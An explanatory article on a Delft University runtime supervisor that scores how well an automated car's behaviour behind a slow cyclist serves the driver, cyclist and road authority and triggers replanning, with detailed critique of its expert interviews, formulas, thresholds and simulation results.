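# Runtime supervision of automated vehicles and robots: checking plans against people's reasons and triggering replanning

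## What the supervisor does and why a safe plan may still need changing

Runtime supervision means checking a machine's behaviour while the machine operates, and correcting it when it falls short of some standard. For automated vehicles and robots, that standard has usually been physical safety. A group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands has built a supervisor that instead checks how well a vehicle's behaviour serves the people it carries, the people it meets on the road and the authorities who set the rules. The supervisor leaves planning and steering to separate software, but triggers a new plan when the behaviour serves any of these people too badly.

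The group's recurring example comes from a video of a real drive. A car running Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla's software for automated driving under a human driver's watch, comes up behind a slow cyclist on a two-way road. The road looks narrow, double solid yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, and the opposite lane is empty. The car stays behind the cyclist for an extended period, as Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues recount in *CARE-Drive* (2026). A human driver ahead, meanwhile, overtook illegally, according to Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*. (The introduction to the same paper has a human driver who "intervenes" and overtakes, which sounds more like the person in the Tesla taking the wheel. Either way, a person passed the cyclist and the software did not.)

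The car's behaviour is safe and legal, but it serves only one of three stakeholders well. The road authority, which the Delft papers call the policymaker, wants vehicles and bicycles to keep to their own lanes for everyone's safety. The driver wants to arrive on time. The cyclist wants to ride safely and comfortably, with plenty of room when a car passes and no car close behind for long stretches. Staying behind the cyclist therefore satisfies the road authority, but it frustrates the driver and makes the cyclist more uncomfortable the longer it lasts.

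Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed the clip to 18 experts on automated vehicles and asked what would happen next. Experts who predicted that the car would stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Only one, a specialist in the law on automated driving, added that it *should* stay behind, while several others said that it should overtake. The researchers asked only for predictions, so the views on what the car should do come from experts who happened to offer them, and the group is small. One expert also pointed out that British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, so most of the conflict disappears below that speed.

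Besides the cyclist example, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation (Suryana, 2026), lists other behaviour that is technically safe but still strikes people as unreasonable: leaving very large gaps, braking while the car in front is far off, and holding exactly to the speed limit on a highway where everyone else drives faster.

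### The parts of the control system

A conventional automated vehicle runs several components in a loop. Perception uses sensor readings to estimate the state of the scene, including the car's position and speed, the location of the lane markings, and the distance to the cyclist ahead. The planner uses this estimate and a destination to compute a planned trajectory, which is a sequence of positions and speeds for the car to follow, each with a time attached. The controller converts the planned trajectory into steering and acceleration at each time step.

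In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) added their supervisor to a system of this kind. Its planner joins short, pre-computed driving segments into a route to the goal. It looks for the route with the lowest total penalty for length, lack of smoothness, closeness to obstacles and use of areas that traffic rules forbid. Normally the penalty for forbidden areas is so large that the opposite lane acts much like an obstacle, so the planned trajectory runs straight ahead in the car's own lane.

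The controller uses model predictive control. At every time step, it uses a simple model of the car's motion to predict where a given series of steering and acceleration commands would take the car from its current position, heading and speed. The prediction covers a short period called the horizon. The controller searches for the series with the lowest penalty. In the Delft system, the penalty rises with distance from the planned trajectory, with errors in heading and speed, and with commands that are large or change abruptly. Limits on steering and acceleration exclude commands the car cannot physically carry out. The car carries out only the first command in the best series. At the next time step, the controller repeats the search from where the car actually is, so small errors do not pile up.

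In the group's simulation without a supervisor, the car gets stuck behind the cyclist. When it catches up, the controller's collision avoidance slows it down. The gap opens, the car accelerates back towards its planned trajectory, and soon it has to slow down again. Each step is sensible given the problem the controller solves, but that problem has no term for the driver's lost time or the cyclist's growing unease. Moving out across the line would increase the controller's cost function, because it would take the car away from its planned trajectory.

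At every time step, the supervisor receives the car's state, its current control commands and its distance from the cyclist. It also keeps running totals, such as the time spent close behind the cyclist. From these it computes a reason score from 0 to 1 for each stakeholder. While every score is at or above its threshold, the supervisor sends nothing, and the planner and controller carry on. If any score is below its threshold, the supervisor counts this as misalignment and signals the planner to replan. The planner then updates its model of the scene, computes a new trajectory and passes it to the controller, which follows it as before.

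The demand to replan might achieve little on its own, since a planner with an unchanged cost function would probably return the same route in the same lane. Suryana and colleagues therefore let the weight on forbidden areas fall temporarily during replanning, so that the search can include routes through the opposite lane. They leave the question of how a planner should choose among those routes to later work.

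### Safety filters, takeovers and constant replanning

A safety filter also monitors a running machine and intervenes, so it is easy to confuse with the supervisor. The filter alters the next control command if that command would breach a safety limit, for instance by braking harder when the gap to the cyclist gets too small. It works on one command at a time and leaves the plan unchanged. A safety filter would not intervene while the vehicle stays behind the cyclist, because every command is safe.

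The supervisor can flag a long run of safe commands because some problems, such as a car following a cyclist too closely, show up only over time. It cannot protect against a collision half a second away, because the planner needs time to compute a new trajectory and the car follows the old one until the new one arrives. A vehicle therefore needs both supervision and collision avoidance. In the Delft system, the controller still handles collision avoidance when the supervisor is added.

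In a human takeover, the driver switches the automation off and drives. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of Tesla users, reports that one driver disengaged when the car tried to swerve into a vehicle alongside on a straight road. Experts also expect takeovers for milder reasons. At least five of the 18 who saw the cyclist clip described the driver taking the wheel to pass. That would solve the driver's problem, but it requires an attentive person who can act in time, and Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, cite takeover times of two to 26 seconds. It also leaves the decision to the person in the car, since the cyclist and the road authority cannot take over. A supervisor leaves the automation driving and gives all three stakeholders a score.

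A planner can also compute a new trajectory at every time step without a supervisor. This keeps the plan up to date with the scene, but it does not change the criterion for choosing a trajectory. If the planner penalizes crossing the line as heavily as hitting an obstacle, it will keep the vehicle behind the cyclist even if it replans ten times a second.

Multi-policy decision-making continuously evaluates a set of candidate driving policies. Suryana and colleagues concede that their supervisor has lower resolution than such methods, and they present it as a complement to them. They see it as simpler and less computationally demanding, since replanning starts only when a score has dropped too far. The reduction in computation is plausible, but the paper reports no computing times to show how large it is.

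### Meaningful human control

The thinking behind the supervisor comes from a debate about weapons. If a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself and kills the wrong people, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. Campaigners and many governments responded by demanding "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and the phrase spread well before anyone had explained in detail what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to explain it in a form that engineers could design for.

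Having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because a person can be present and still lack the information to judge, or lack influence over the parts of the process that matter most. In the extreme case, the person only presses a button when a light goes on. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that time is short and that people tend to accept passively whatever an automated system proposes. All of these problems apply to a driver who has watched a car drive itself for an hour.

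Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on guidance control rather than presence. Guidance control is a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are morally responsible for their actions. Liu and Xu (2025) summarise its two requirements in *Human-controllable AI*. An action must come from a mechanism that recognises and responds to reasons for and against the action, especially strong ones, and the mechanism must be the agent's own.

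These ideas become two design conditions when applied to actions that people perform through machines. The tracking condition requires the system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that it always be possible to trace the outcome of the system's operation back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. According to Calvert and colleagues, that person must understand what the system can do and that the moral consequences may fall on them. A driver, a designer or a control centre employee could qualify, and neither condition requires anyone to be operating the car.

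In the cyclist case, tracking means that the car's choice between waiting and passing should depend on reasons such as the cyclist's safety and the driver's appointment, and on whether the opposite lane is empty. Tracing means that if the car crosses the double line and something goes wrong, some person approved a design that allowed the crossing and understood what they were approving. The supervisor is mainly a tool for tracking. Its scores leave a readable record of why the car changed its plan, which may help with tracing to a limited extent. Suryana concludes from simulator experiments that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

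Whose reasons count is not fully settled. The 2018 formulation refers to the people who design and deploy the system, a group that does not include the cyclist. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) addressed the question for dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or the automation can drive. Their framework sorts reasons and agents by their relation to the system's behaviour. In Suryana's account of it, reasons fall on four levels. Normative reasons express moral values, such as protecting the cyclist's life. Strategic reasons concern the whole trip, including its route and how much risk to tolerate. Tactical reasons concern manoeuvres such as overtaking, and operational reasons concern immediate steering and braking.

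The Delft supervisor uses a broad definition of relevant humans that covers drivers, other road users and policymakers. The choice of definition is more moral than technical, and it determines who gets a score.

### Reasons, intentions and instructions

In this literature, a reason is a consideration that counts for or against a behaviour. In their expert study, Suryana and colleagues specify that they mean normative reasons, which justify an action, rather than motivational reasons, which explain why somebody acted. They also distinguish a reason from the behaviour it supports. For example, the safety of vulnerable road users is the reason for the behaviour of slowing down near pedestrians.

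An intention is what a person has settled on doing. The driver behind the cyclist intends to overtake, and the reason is the meeting at the office. If a lorry then appears in the opposite lane, the driver may still intend to overtake, even though the reasons against overtaking now outweigh the reasons for it.

An instruction tells the machine what to do, but not necessarily why. The double line is an instruction not to cross, and the reason for it is to protect people from head-on collisions. An instruction can also permit crossing. *Automated Vehicles* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) describes a hypothetical car stuck behind double-parked vehicles until a traffic management centre gives it permission to cross a solid line. In that case, a person judges the situation for the car. A supervisor is meant to prompt the same manoeuvre from the reasons themselves, without a person at the centre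 having to decide.

The Delft papers use these terms loosely. The questionnaire for the experts refers to the three people's "intentions", and the supervision paper describes reasons as values that show up in drivers' plans and intentions. The distinction is still worth keeping, because the same reason can favour opposite behaviours. One expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another cited it as a reason to overtake, to avoid disrupting traffic. A list of approved behaviours would not show that both rest on the same reason.

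It also explains why tracking takes more than good behaviour. Suppose two cars wait behind the cyclist while a lorry approaches. One waits because the lorry makes passing dangerous, the other because its software never crosses a solid line. As long as the lorry is coming, nobody could tell them apart. Then the lorry goes by. The first car overtakes and the second stays where it is, and it turns out that the second car's behaviour had matched people's reasons only by coincidence. So tracking is a claim about what the system *would* do: if the relevant reasons changed, or the facts that bear on them, the behaviour would change too, and in a fitting direction. (A car that grew keener to overtake as the oncoming gap shrank would be responsive as well, but nobody would want to ride in it.)

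A single drive therefore cannot establish tracking. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana and colleagues test for it in AI models that take in images and text and recommend a manoeuvre. They vary the time to collision with an oncoming car, the presence of a vehicle behind, the passenger's urgency and the time already spent following, and record whether the recommendation changes. A supervisor that uses reason scores has some of this responsiveness built in, because a longer wait lowers the driver's score until it triggers replanning. Critics can fairly object that such a supervisor responds to formulas about people's reasons and not to the reasons themselves.

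## Turning people's reasons into scores

The supervisor depends on three formulas, one each for the road authority, the cyclist and the driver. The evidence for them comes from expert interviews about which reasons an automated vehicle should respect, and from studies of cyclists and drivers that help show when a behaviour starts to go against those reasons.

### The expert interviews

In the interviews, 18 experts watched the clip of the car behind the cyclist. Suryana gives the fullest account in chapter 2 of his dissertation. The researchers invited 35 people, found through their professional networks and then through referrals, and 18 agreed. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry, in fields such as motion planning, human factors, ethics and law. The participants listed came from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, although the dissertation gives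 the number of countries as seven, which was the figure for everyone invited. Nobody on the list worked for a road authority, and nobody took part simply as a cyclist or a passenger, so the interviews record what specialists think such people's reasons are, or ought to be.

Before they saw the clip, the experts answered three open questions: what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, which moral aspects it should consider, and how these might affect the plan. The researchers split the answers into single statements and noted for each one the behaviour the expert recommended, the reason for it, the person or group whose reason it was, and the layer it belonged to.

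The layers are the normative, strategic, tactical and operational levels of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's framework. At the normative layer, experts wanted pedestrians and passengers treated equally regardless of wealth or identity. At the strategic layer, they wanted the car to consider a passenger's wish to arrive sooner. At the tactical layer, one expert wanted the car to leave extra room when something blocks the view and a pedestrian might step out. At the operational layer, another wanted the car to monitor its surroundings continuously so it could respond as soon as conditions changed.

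The researchers then grouped the statements into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort, fairness, environmental impact and adaptation to local driving customs. All 13 had come up by the 14th interview, so a few more interviews with similar people would probably have added little.

The sorting into layers is much less reliable. The coders first worked independently, and Suryana reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than expected by chance. One pair of coders reached 0.77 for moral reasons and another pair 0.62 for tactical ones, but the values were only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.00 to 0.18 for operational ones. The coders settled every disagreement by discussion, but another team might not produce the same list. This has little effect on the scores because the formulas don't use the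 layers.

After the clip, the experts were asked to rank three intentions, one for each stakeholder, by how much each should count. One expert refused, saying that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter. The other 17 answered as follows.

| Stakeholder | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Road policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

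Experts who put the cyclist first mostly pointed out that a cyclist has no protection in a crash. But the question's wording favored the cyclist by giving the cyclist a concern for safety and the passenger a concern for punctuality, so the ranking doesn't show whether experts were prioritizing a vulnerable person or putting safety ahead of punctuality. The order might have changed if the question had set the passenger's safety against the cyclist's wish for a quieter ride.

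Suryana uses the rankings and the experts' explanations to derive conditions for departing from a traffic rule. The car obeys the law by default, but may depart from it when strict obedience would conflict with the safety of vulnerable road users, or with a collective interest such as sparing people confusion, discomfort or indirect risk. It must keep everyone fully safe while doing so. For one expert, this meant an empty opposite lane; for another, enough distance from the cyclist. The departure must also serve the public good, not just the convenience of the car's occupants.

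Two of the experts were strict about traffic rules in some cases and lenient in others, depending on what following the rule would do. One, a human factors researcher, argued in general terms that a car should follow traffic rules even where moral guidance is unclear, but after watching the clip gave reasons why this car should overtake. The other, a safety consultant, wanted automated vehicles to obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers ignore it, but also to match the speed of surrounding traffic when that is safer than the posted limit.

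### From 13 kinds of reason to three formulas

In their July 2025 supervision paper, Suryana and colleagues score only a few of these reasons: keeping to the lane, the cyclist's safety and comfort, and the driver's time. They don't score other reasons that experts raised about the same clip, such as one expert's concern for drivers queueing behind the car and another's about emissions from disrupted traffic. The questionnaire named all three stakeholders in advance, so the choice of stakeholders didn't come from the interviews either.

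The formulas share one shape. A score stays at 1 until the behaviour passes some limit, and then it decays exponentially:

score = e^(−0.2 × excess)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and the excess is the number of metres or seconds beyond the limit. With a decay rate of 0.2, a score halves roughly every 3.5 metres or 3.5 seconds. One more metre over the centre line therefore lowers the road authority's score by the same proportion as one more second of waiting lowers the driver's. The paper does not justify treating a metre and a second as equivalent, and says only that the constants can change to suit how fast the scores should fall.

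Suryana and colleagues justify the exponential shape by citing Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 work on decisions under risk, which found that people overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones. From this they infer that perceived risk shifts rapidly once a threshold is crossed. The inference is a stretch, because Tversky and Kahneman studied choices between gambles, and seconds spent behind a bicycle are not probabilities. Their other argument, computational simplicity, is more convincing because the curve needs one constant and never drops below zero. They also fairly describe the formulas as a representative model that others can adjust.

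These are the limits, with some worked values. The cyclist's values use a corrected version of the formula, for a reason explained below.

| Score | Stays at 1 while | Values beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Road authority | the car is on its own side of the centre line | 1 m over: 0.82; 2 m over: 0.67; 3.5 m over: 0.50 |
| Cyclist | the car is more than 8 m away | 5 m away in the first 5 s: 0.55; 5 m away after 10 s: 0.20; 3 m away after 10 s: 0.14 |
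| Driver | the car is more than 12 m from the cyclist, or has spent less than 10 s within 12 m | after 12 s: 0.67; after 15 s: 0.37; after 20 s: 0.14 |

### The road authority's score

The road authority's score depends only on the car's sideways distance beyond the centre line, and it falls slowly relative to the width of a road. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, a companion paper by Suryana and colleagues, uses nearly the same formulas to compare whole trajectories and describes a road with lanes 3.5 m wide. A car driving down the middle of the opposite lane on that road is 1.75 m over the line and scores 0.705. This is just above the supervisor's threshold of 0.7, so with these constants the road authority's score would not trigger a new plan even though the car is entirely on the wrong side. At the far edge of the road, the car would still score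 0.50.

The score at each moment is also the same whether the car spends two seconds or a minute in the opposite lane, and whether or not a lorry is approaching. The authority painted the line to protect people from collisions, and that reason is far stronger when a lorry is coming. So the formula measures obedience to the instruction but leaves out the reason behind it. The controller's collision avoidance may well deal with the lorry, but the score wouldn't show why the authority objected.

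The supervision paper cites the expert interviews as evidence, stating that the experts preferred the car to overtake gently and return to its lane promptly. Suryana's dissertation chapter on the interviews gives conditions for crossing the line but reports no such preference about how to cross it. The finding may come from a later part of the interviews, in which experts assessed alternative manoeuvres over time. Suryana and colleagues left that part for future work when they published the interviews in 2025, and the chapter does not analyse it. Even if the experts did say this, the formula does not capture how promptly the car returns, because it contains only distance, not time.

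It is also debatable whether legality should come in degrees. The companion paper concedes that law enforcement may see compliance as a yes-or-no matter. But a yes-or-no score would drop to 0 as soon as the car crossed a double line, so every overtaking manoeuvre would count as misalignment for as long as it lasted, even one that the supervisor had triggered.

A graded score avoids this, and it agrees with the experts' view that rule compliance is conditional. But their conditions concerned an empty lane, the cyclist's safety and the public good, while the score is based on distance from the line. The law may also permit the pass. The companion paper's cyclist rides at 5 km/h (about 3 mph), slow enough for the British exception that one expert mentioned. In that case the road authority would have no complaint, but its score would still fall.

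### The cyclist's score

The cyclist's score is a safety part multiplied by a comfort part, so a good value in one cannot make up for a bad value in the other. The safety part depends on how close the car is, with a limit of 8 m. The comfort part depends on the total time the car has spent within those 8 m, with a limit of 5 s. When the car is 5 m behind the cyclist, the safety part is 0.55. If the car stays there for 10 s, the comfort part falls to 0.37 and the score to 0.20.

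The safety part contains a mistake in print. In the supervision paper it reads, for a car at distance d within the 8 m limit:

safety = 1 / e^(0.2 × (d − 8))

At 3 m the formula gives 2.72, although every score is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. The score even rises as the car gets closer, reaching 4.95 at contact. The companion paper reverses the subtraction to 8 − d, which gives a sensible 0.37 at 3 m. Suryana's June 2026 dissertation has the faulty version in chapter 3 and the corrected one in chapter 4.

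The simulation probably used the correct version of the formula, since the supervision paper describes scores that drop while the car passes close to the cyclist. The error still matters to anyone who builds a supervisor from the published formula, because their car could follow the cyclist at 3 m for 10 seconds before the cyclist's score fell to 1.

The supervision paper also uses "distance" inconsistently. In its text, it represents the cyclist's reason by lateral distance, the room at the cyclist's side, but its formula uses the distance between car and cyclist in any direction. A car can reasonably stay 8 m behind a bicycle, but it cannot leave that much room when passing one on the companion paper's road, which is only 7 m wide. Overtaking on such a road therefore always lowers the cyclist's score, even if the driver is considerate.

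The supervision paper cites two sources for its choice of variables: a 2018 Irish Road Safety Authority report on minimum passing distances, which is relevant to side room, and a field test at Delft. It cites the same field test for the constants, along with Hagemeister and Bertram's 2024 study of reported pushy driving against cyclists in Germany. It does not say which constant came from which study.

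In the field test, reported in *Safety Assessment of the Interaction Between an Automated Vehicle and a Cyclist* (Oskina, Farah and colleagues, 2023), 25 experienced cyclists in their mid-twenties rode along a closed 200-metre stretch of street while a car followed or overtook them. On some rides the researchers told the cyclist that the car was driving itself and put a "self-driving" sticker on its side, but a person drove it every time. The car always followed 3 m behind the cyclist. On overtaking rides, it followed for 20 seconds and then passed with 1.5 m or 3.5 m of side room. After each ride the cyclist rated the risk on a scale up to 100.

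This experiment can't produce a limit of 8 m, because the following distance never varied. It can't produce a limit of 5 s either, because the cyclists gave only one rating per ride and nobody knows which moment it reflects, a limitation that Oskina and colleagues acknowledge. The test does support the general idea that being followed gets worse with time. Towards the end of the following rides, cyclists sped up and began to look over their shoulders, which made them lose some balance and move closer to the kerb.

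The formula seems to exaggerate the size of the effect. In the researchers' statistical model, a following car that the cyclist believed to be automated added about 5.5 points out of 100 to the perceived risk, compared with riding with no car around. For the same ride, the corrected formula gives a score of 0.37 at the start, 0.02 after 20 seconds, and practically zero by the end, after roughly 40 seconds at the speeds in the test. A score close to zero is supposed to mean complete dissatisfaction, and nothing in the ratings looks like that, although they measure risk rather than comfort, and a cyclist may feel fairly safe and still hate having a car there.

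Cyclists also rated overtaking by a supposedly automated car as riskier than following. The comparison is slightly confounded because the overtaking rides included 20 seconds of following. With 3.5 m of side room, cyclists rated the two manoeuvres about equally risky. If side room counts as the distance, the safety part of the formula roughly matches the cyclists' order, giving 0.41 for passing at 3.5 m, 0.37 for following at 3 m and 0.27 for passing at 1.5 m. But after 20 seconds within 8 m, the comfort part cuts each of these values to a twentieth, which makes the differences between them very small.

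When Oskina and colleagues asked what had influenced the ratings, distance to the vehicle accounted for 31% of the answers, its size and noise for 24% and its speed for 20%. The formula includes only distance, so a car passing at 30 km/h gets the same safety value as one passing at 60 km/h at the same distance.

### The driver's score

The driver's score has the same form as the cyclist's comfort part, with wider limits. It depends on the total time the car has spent within 12 m of the cyclist. It starts to fall after 10 seconds, reaching 0.67 after 12 seconds and 0.14 after 20.

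On the companion paper's road, the speed limit is 30 km/h and the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, so spending 20 seconds behind the bicycle delays the driver by about 17 seconds. Few people would be almost completely dissatisfied with a car over a 17-second delay unless they were already late. The formula doesn't account for lateness, so the score falls at the same rate on the way to an important meeting as on a day off. It also leaves out comfort. A jerky drive behind the cyclist scores the same as a smooth one, although one expert wanted automated vehicles to avoid harsh braking for the sake of the people on board.

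The supervision paper supports the link between following and frustration with a 2010 study by Lee, who measured drivers' frustration in a simulator. The companion paper cites a 2013 study by Naveteur and colleagues as linking waiting time and time pressure to impatience. That study dealt with drivers who had to stop their cars in the road. Standing still may well feel different from driving slowly behind a bicycle, where the driver makes some progress and may hope to get past. For the limits of 12 m and 10 s, the supervision paper again cites the field test and the German study of pushy driving. Oskina and colleagues measured cyclists' reactions and told the driver what distance to keep, so their test doesn't show how long a driver is willing to wait.

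The driver's score also fits poorly with the interviews. The experts ranked the passenger's punctuality lowest and did not accept the occupants' convenience as sufficient reason to break a rule. But the formula uses the same decay rate for the driver's time as for everything else, and a low driver's score alone is enough to trigger replanning.

The formula's most serious defect is how it counts time. In the companion paper's version, the total grows only at time steps when the car is within 12 m of a cyclist, and it never resets. But the score depends on the total only while the gap is 12 m or less. Suppose the driver has waited for 20 seconds and the score is 0.14. If the car drops back to 12.5 m, the score jumps to 1, although the driver is no closer to the office. When the gap closes to 11.5 m, the score immediately returns to 0.14. This could happen repeatedly behind a cyclist, because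 the controller keeps slowing down and catching up.

The total also carries over from one cyclist to the next. If the car meets a second bicycle ten minutes later, the driver's score drops to 0.14 as soon as the gap falls to 12 m. This is perhaps defensible for the driver, who can lose patience over a whole trip. But the cyclist's comfort part counts time the same way, which makes no sense because the second cyclist would start with a low score for time the car spent behind someone else.

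A car that stays 13 m behind the cyclist keeps all three scores at 1, because it is in its own lane, more than 8 m from the cyclist and more than 12 m away by the driver's measure. Thirteen metres is the ordinary two-second following distance behind a cyclist riding at 23 km/h. The supervisor would never flag this car, even if it followed the cyclist for half an hour with the opposite lane empty. A score that measured the driver's delay relative to an unhindered trip would reveal the problem, because the delay grows however far back the car stays.

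## One supervision loop, step by step

At every time step, the Delft supervisor compares its three scores with a threshold and triggers replanning if any score is below the threshold. In simulation, this routine got a car past a slow cyclist and roughly halved its travel time. The rule is simple enough to calculate by hand when each stakeholder's score would trigger a new plan.

### The trigger

Suryana and colleagues use a threshold of 0.7 for every stakeholder. Replanning starts when

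lowest of the three scores < 0.7

Because the rule uses the lowest score, a perfect score for the road authority cannot make up for a poor one for the driver. The size of the shortfall doesn't matter either, so one score of 0.69 triggers the same response as three scores of zero.

All three formulas decay at the same rate, so a single calculation gives the crossing point for each of them. Setting e^(−0.2 × excess) equal to 0.7 and taking logarithms gives

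excess = ln(1/0.7) / 0.2 ≈ 1.78

A score therefore falls below 0.7 once the behaviour is 1.78 units past its limit. The driver tolerates 10 seconds close behind the cyclist, so the driver's score triggers replanning after 11.78 seconds. The road authority's score triggers it when the car is 1.78 m over the centre line, assuming the formula measures in metres. The safety part of the cyclist's score falls below 0.7 when the car comes within 6.22 m.

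The cyclist's score also has a comfort part, which falls once the car has spent 5 seconds within 8 m. Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents, so the cyclist's score triggers replanning when the number of metres the car is inside the 8 m limit plus the number of seconds beyond the first 5 exceeds 1.78. A car 7 m behind the bicycle triggers replanning after 5.78 seconds, and a car 6 m behind triggers it immediately.

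The table shows how the crossing points would move with a different threshold.

| Threshold | Driver: time within 12 m | Road authority: distance over the line | Cyclist: distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.5 s | 0.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 0.8 | 11.1 s | 1.1 m | 6.9 m |
| 0.7 | 11.8 s | 1.8 m | 6.2 m |
| 0.6 | 12.6 s | 2.6 m | 5.4 m |
| 0.5 | 13.5 s | 3.5 m | 4.5 m |

Suryana and colleagues warn that a low threshold might delay intervention, while a high one could cause too much replanning. The choice matters little for the driver but a great deal for the road authority. For the driver, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 delays the trigger by about three seconds, and most of the wait comes from the 10-second tolerance. For the road authority, on a road with 3.5 m lanes, a threshold of 0.9 allows the car to stray half a metre over the line, while 0.5 allows it to reach the far edge of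 the road.

A car in the middle of the opposite lane scores 0.705, just above the threshold of 0.7, so it does not trigger replanning. A threshold of 0.71 would have triggered it. The paper lists 0.7 among values attributed to empirical studies of cyclists and drivers, but it does not show how to derive 0.7 from those studies. Its discussion also mentions "adaptive thresholds", although the experiment uses a fixed threshold.

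### The search for a new path

When a score falls below 0.7, the planner updates its model of the scene and searches again. The planner comes from a traffic simulator for intersections and roundabouts that Rahmani, Calvert and van Arem (2025) describe in detail in *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions*. The planner builds routes from short driving segments called motion primitives, each with a fixed steering angle. Each segment takes the car to a new position and heading, where the planner can choose from the same segments again, so the number of possible routes grows quickly. With the nine segments that Rahmani and colleagues used in their tests, there are 59,049 possible sequences of five moves.

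The planner searches these routes with A* (pronounced "A-star"), a standard algorithm for finding the lowest-cost route without trying them all. For each position it reaches, A* adds the cost of the route so far, g, to an estimate of the remaining cost, h. It continues from the position with the lowest total, f = g + h, and stops when that position is the goal. On a road map, h could be the straight-line distance to the destination, which would steer the search away from roads that lead in the wrong direction. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, A* returns the lowest-cost route.

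Rahmani and colleagues build their estimate from the distance to the goal, the direction the car is facing and the steering effort. In one benchmark, the search examined 22 positions and took 0.02 seconds. With distance alone as the estimate, it examined 12,430 positions and took more than six seconds. However, the settings they list weight steering effort at 15 in the estimate but only 5 in the actual cost. The estimate may therefore be too high in places, in which case A* would no longer be guaranteed to find the lowest-cost route.

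The original planner's search discards any segment that enters an area forbidden by traffic rules. It could therefore never produce a route across the double line, however often a supervisor triggered replanning. Suryana and colleagues replaced this ban with the penalty that can decrease after a trigger.

An example with invented numbers shows how the penalty for driving in the opposite lane changes the planner's choice of route. Suppose the straight route has a penalty of 40 for its length and 500 for running into the cyclist, for a total of 540. A route around the cyclist has a penalty of 48 for length and steering, plus a penalty for each of the 15 m it spends in the opposite lane. If that penalty is 100 per metre, the second route totals 1,548 and the planner chooses the straight one, but at 1 per metre the second route totals 63 and the planner chooses it instead.

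The example assumes that the planner counts the cyclist as an obstacle; otherwise, the lower penalty would not change the route. Rahmani and colleagues' planner avoids only stationary obstacles and leaves moving road users to a separate collision-avoidance module. If the map shows an empty lane ahead, the planner will still choose to go straight down it. The scene update therefore presumably adds the cyclist to the map, though Suryana and colleagues do not describe what the update contains.

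If the cyclist is mapped as a stationary obstacle, the new path curves around where the cyclist was when the search began. A cyclist riding at 5 km/h moves about 7 m in five seconds, so the car could start returning to its lane too early. The simulated car got past the cyclist, so either the planner allowed for this movement or the path left enough room.

The planner then passes the new path to the controller, which follows it closely. In Rahmani and colleagues' settings, the controller penalises drifting sideways off the path 20 times as heavily as running ahead or behind along it, and it plans only 1.3 seconds ahead, in 13 steps of 0.1 seconds. With these settings, the controller would hardly steer the vehicle out of its lane to overtake unless the planned path left the lane.

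### The two simulated runs

Suryana and colleagues ran the scenario once with the supervisor and once without it. Without it, the car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal after 35 seconds, speeding up and slowing down all the way. When the collision-avoidance module in Rahmani and colleagues' simulator predicts a collision, it plans a steady deceleration to a complete stop before the point of conflict. It does not match the other road user's speed, so the car kept falling back and catching up.

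The driver's score began to fall at 10 seconds and was close to zero by the end, consistent with the formula's value of 0.007 after 35 seconds. The cyclist's score rose and fell with the gap but declined overall as the time at close range added up. The road authority's score stayed at 1 because the car never left its lane.

With the supervisor, the car behaved the same way for the first 11 seconds. At 11.5 seconds, the supervisor detected that the driver's score was below 0.7 and triggered replanning. The car crossed into the opposite lane, passed the cyclist, returned to its own lane and reached the goal after 18 seconds. The scores of the cyclist and the road authority fell during the manoeuvre, but all three scores returned to 1 afterwards.

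The reported trigger time of 11.5 seconds is slightly earlier than the published formula predicts. Even if the car was within 12 m of the cyclist from the start, the driver's score would still be 0.74 at that time and would not fall below 0.7 until 11.78 seconds. The difference could come from rounding or from constants slightly different from those in print, and it doesn't affect whether the supervisor works.

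It is more surprising that the driver's score triggered first, because the cyclist's time limits are stricter. By the corrected formula, the car can spend at most 6.78 seconds within 8 m of the bicycle before the cyclist's score triggers. For the driver's score to trigger first, the car must therefore have spent at least 4.7 of those 11.5 seconds between 8 m and 12 m behind the bicycle and never come closer than 6.2 m. The stop-and-go driving may have kept it at that distance. The misprinted formula, in which closeness raises the cyclist's score, would also delay the cyclist's trigger, so the order of events fits either version. The result depends on the following distance. A car that followed at 3 m, as in the Delft field test with real cyclists, would have triggered replanning on the cyclist's behalf at once.

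All three scores returned to 1, but the driver's score did so only once the car was more than 12 m from the cyclist. A driver still annoyed about the wait would get the same score.

### Triggers in the middle of an overtake

Overtaking a cyclist sets off the trigger. When a car passes with 1.5 m of side room, the cyclist's score is about 0.27 under the corrected formula, and lower if the car has already spent more than 5 seconds within 8 m. On a 7 m wide road, like the one in the companion paper by Suryana and colleagues, no car can leave more than 6.2 m between itself and a cyclist as it passes, so every overtake would count as misalignment.

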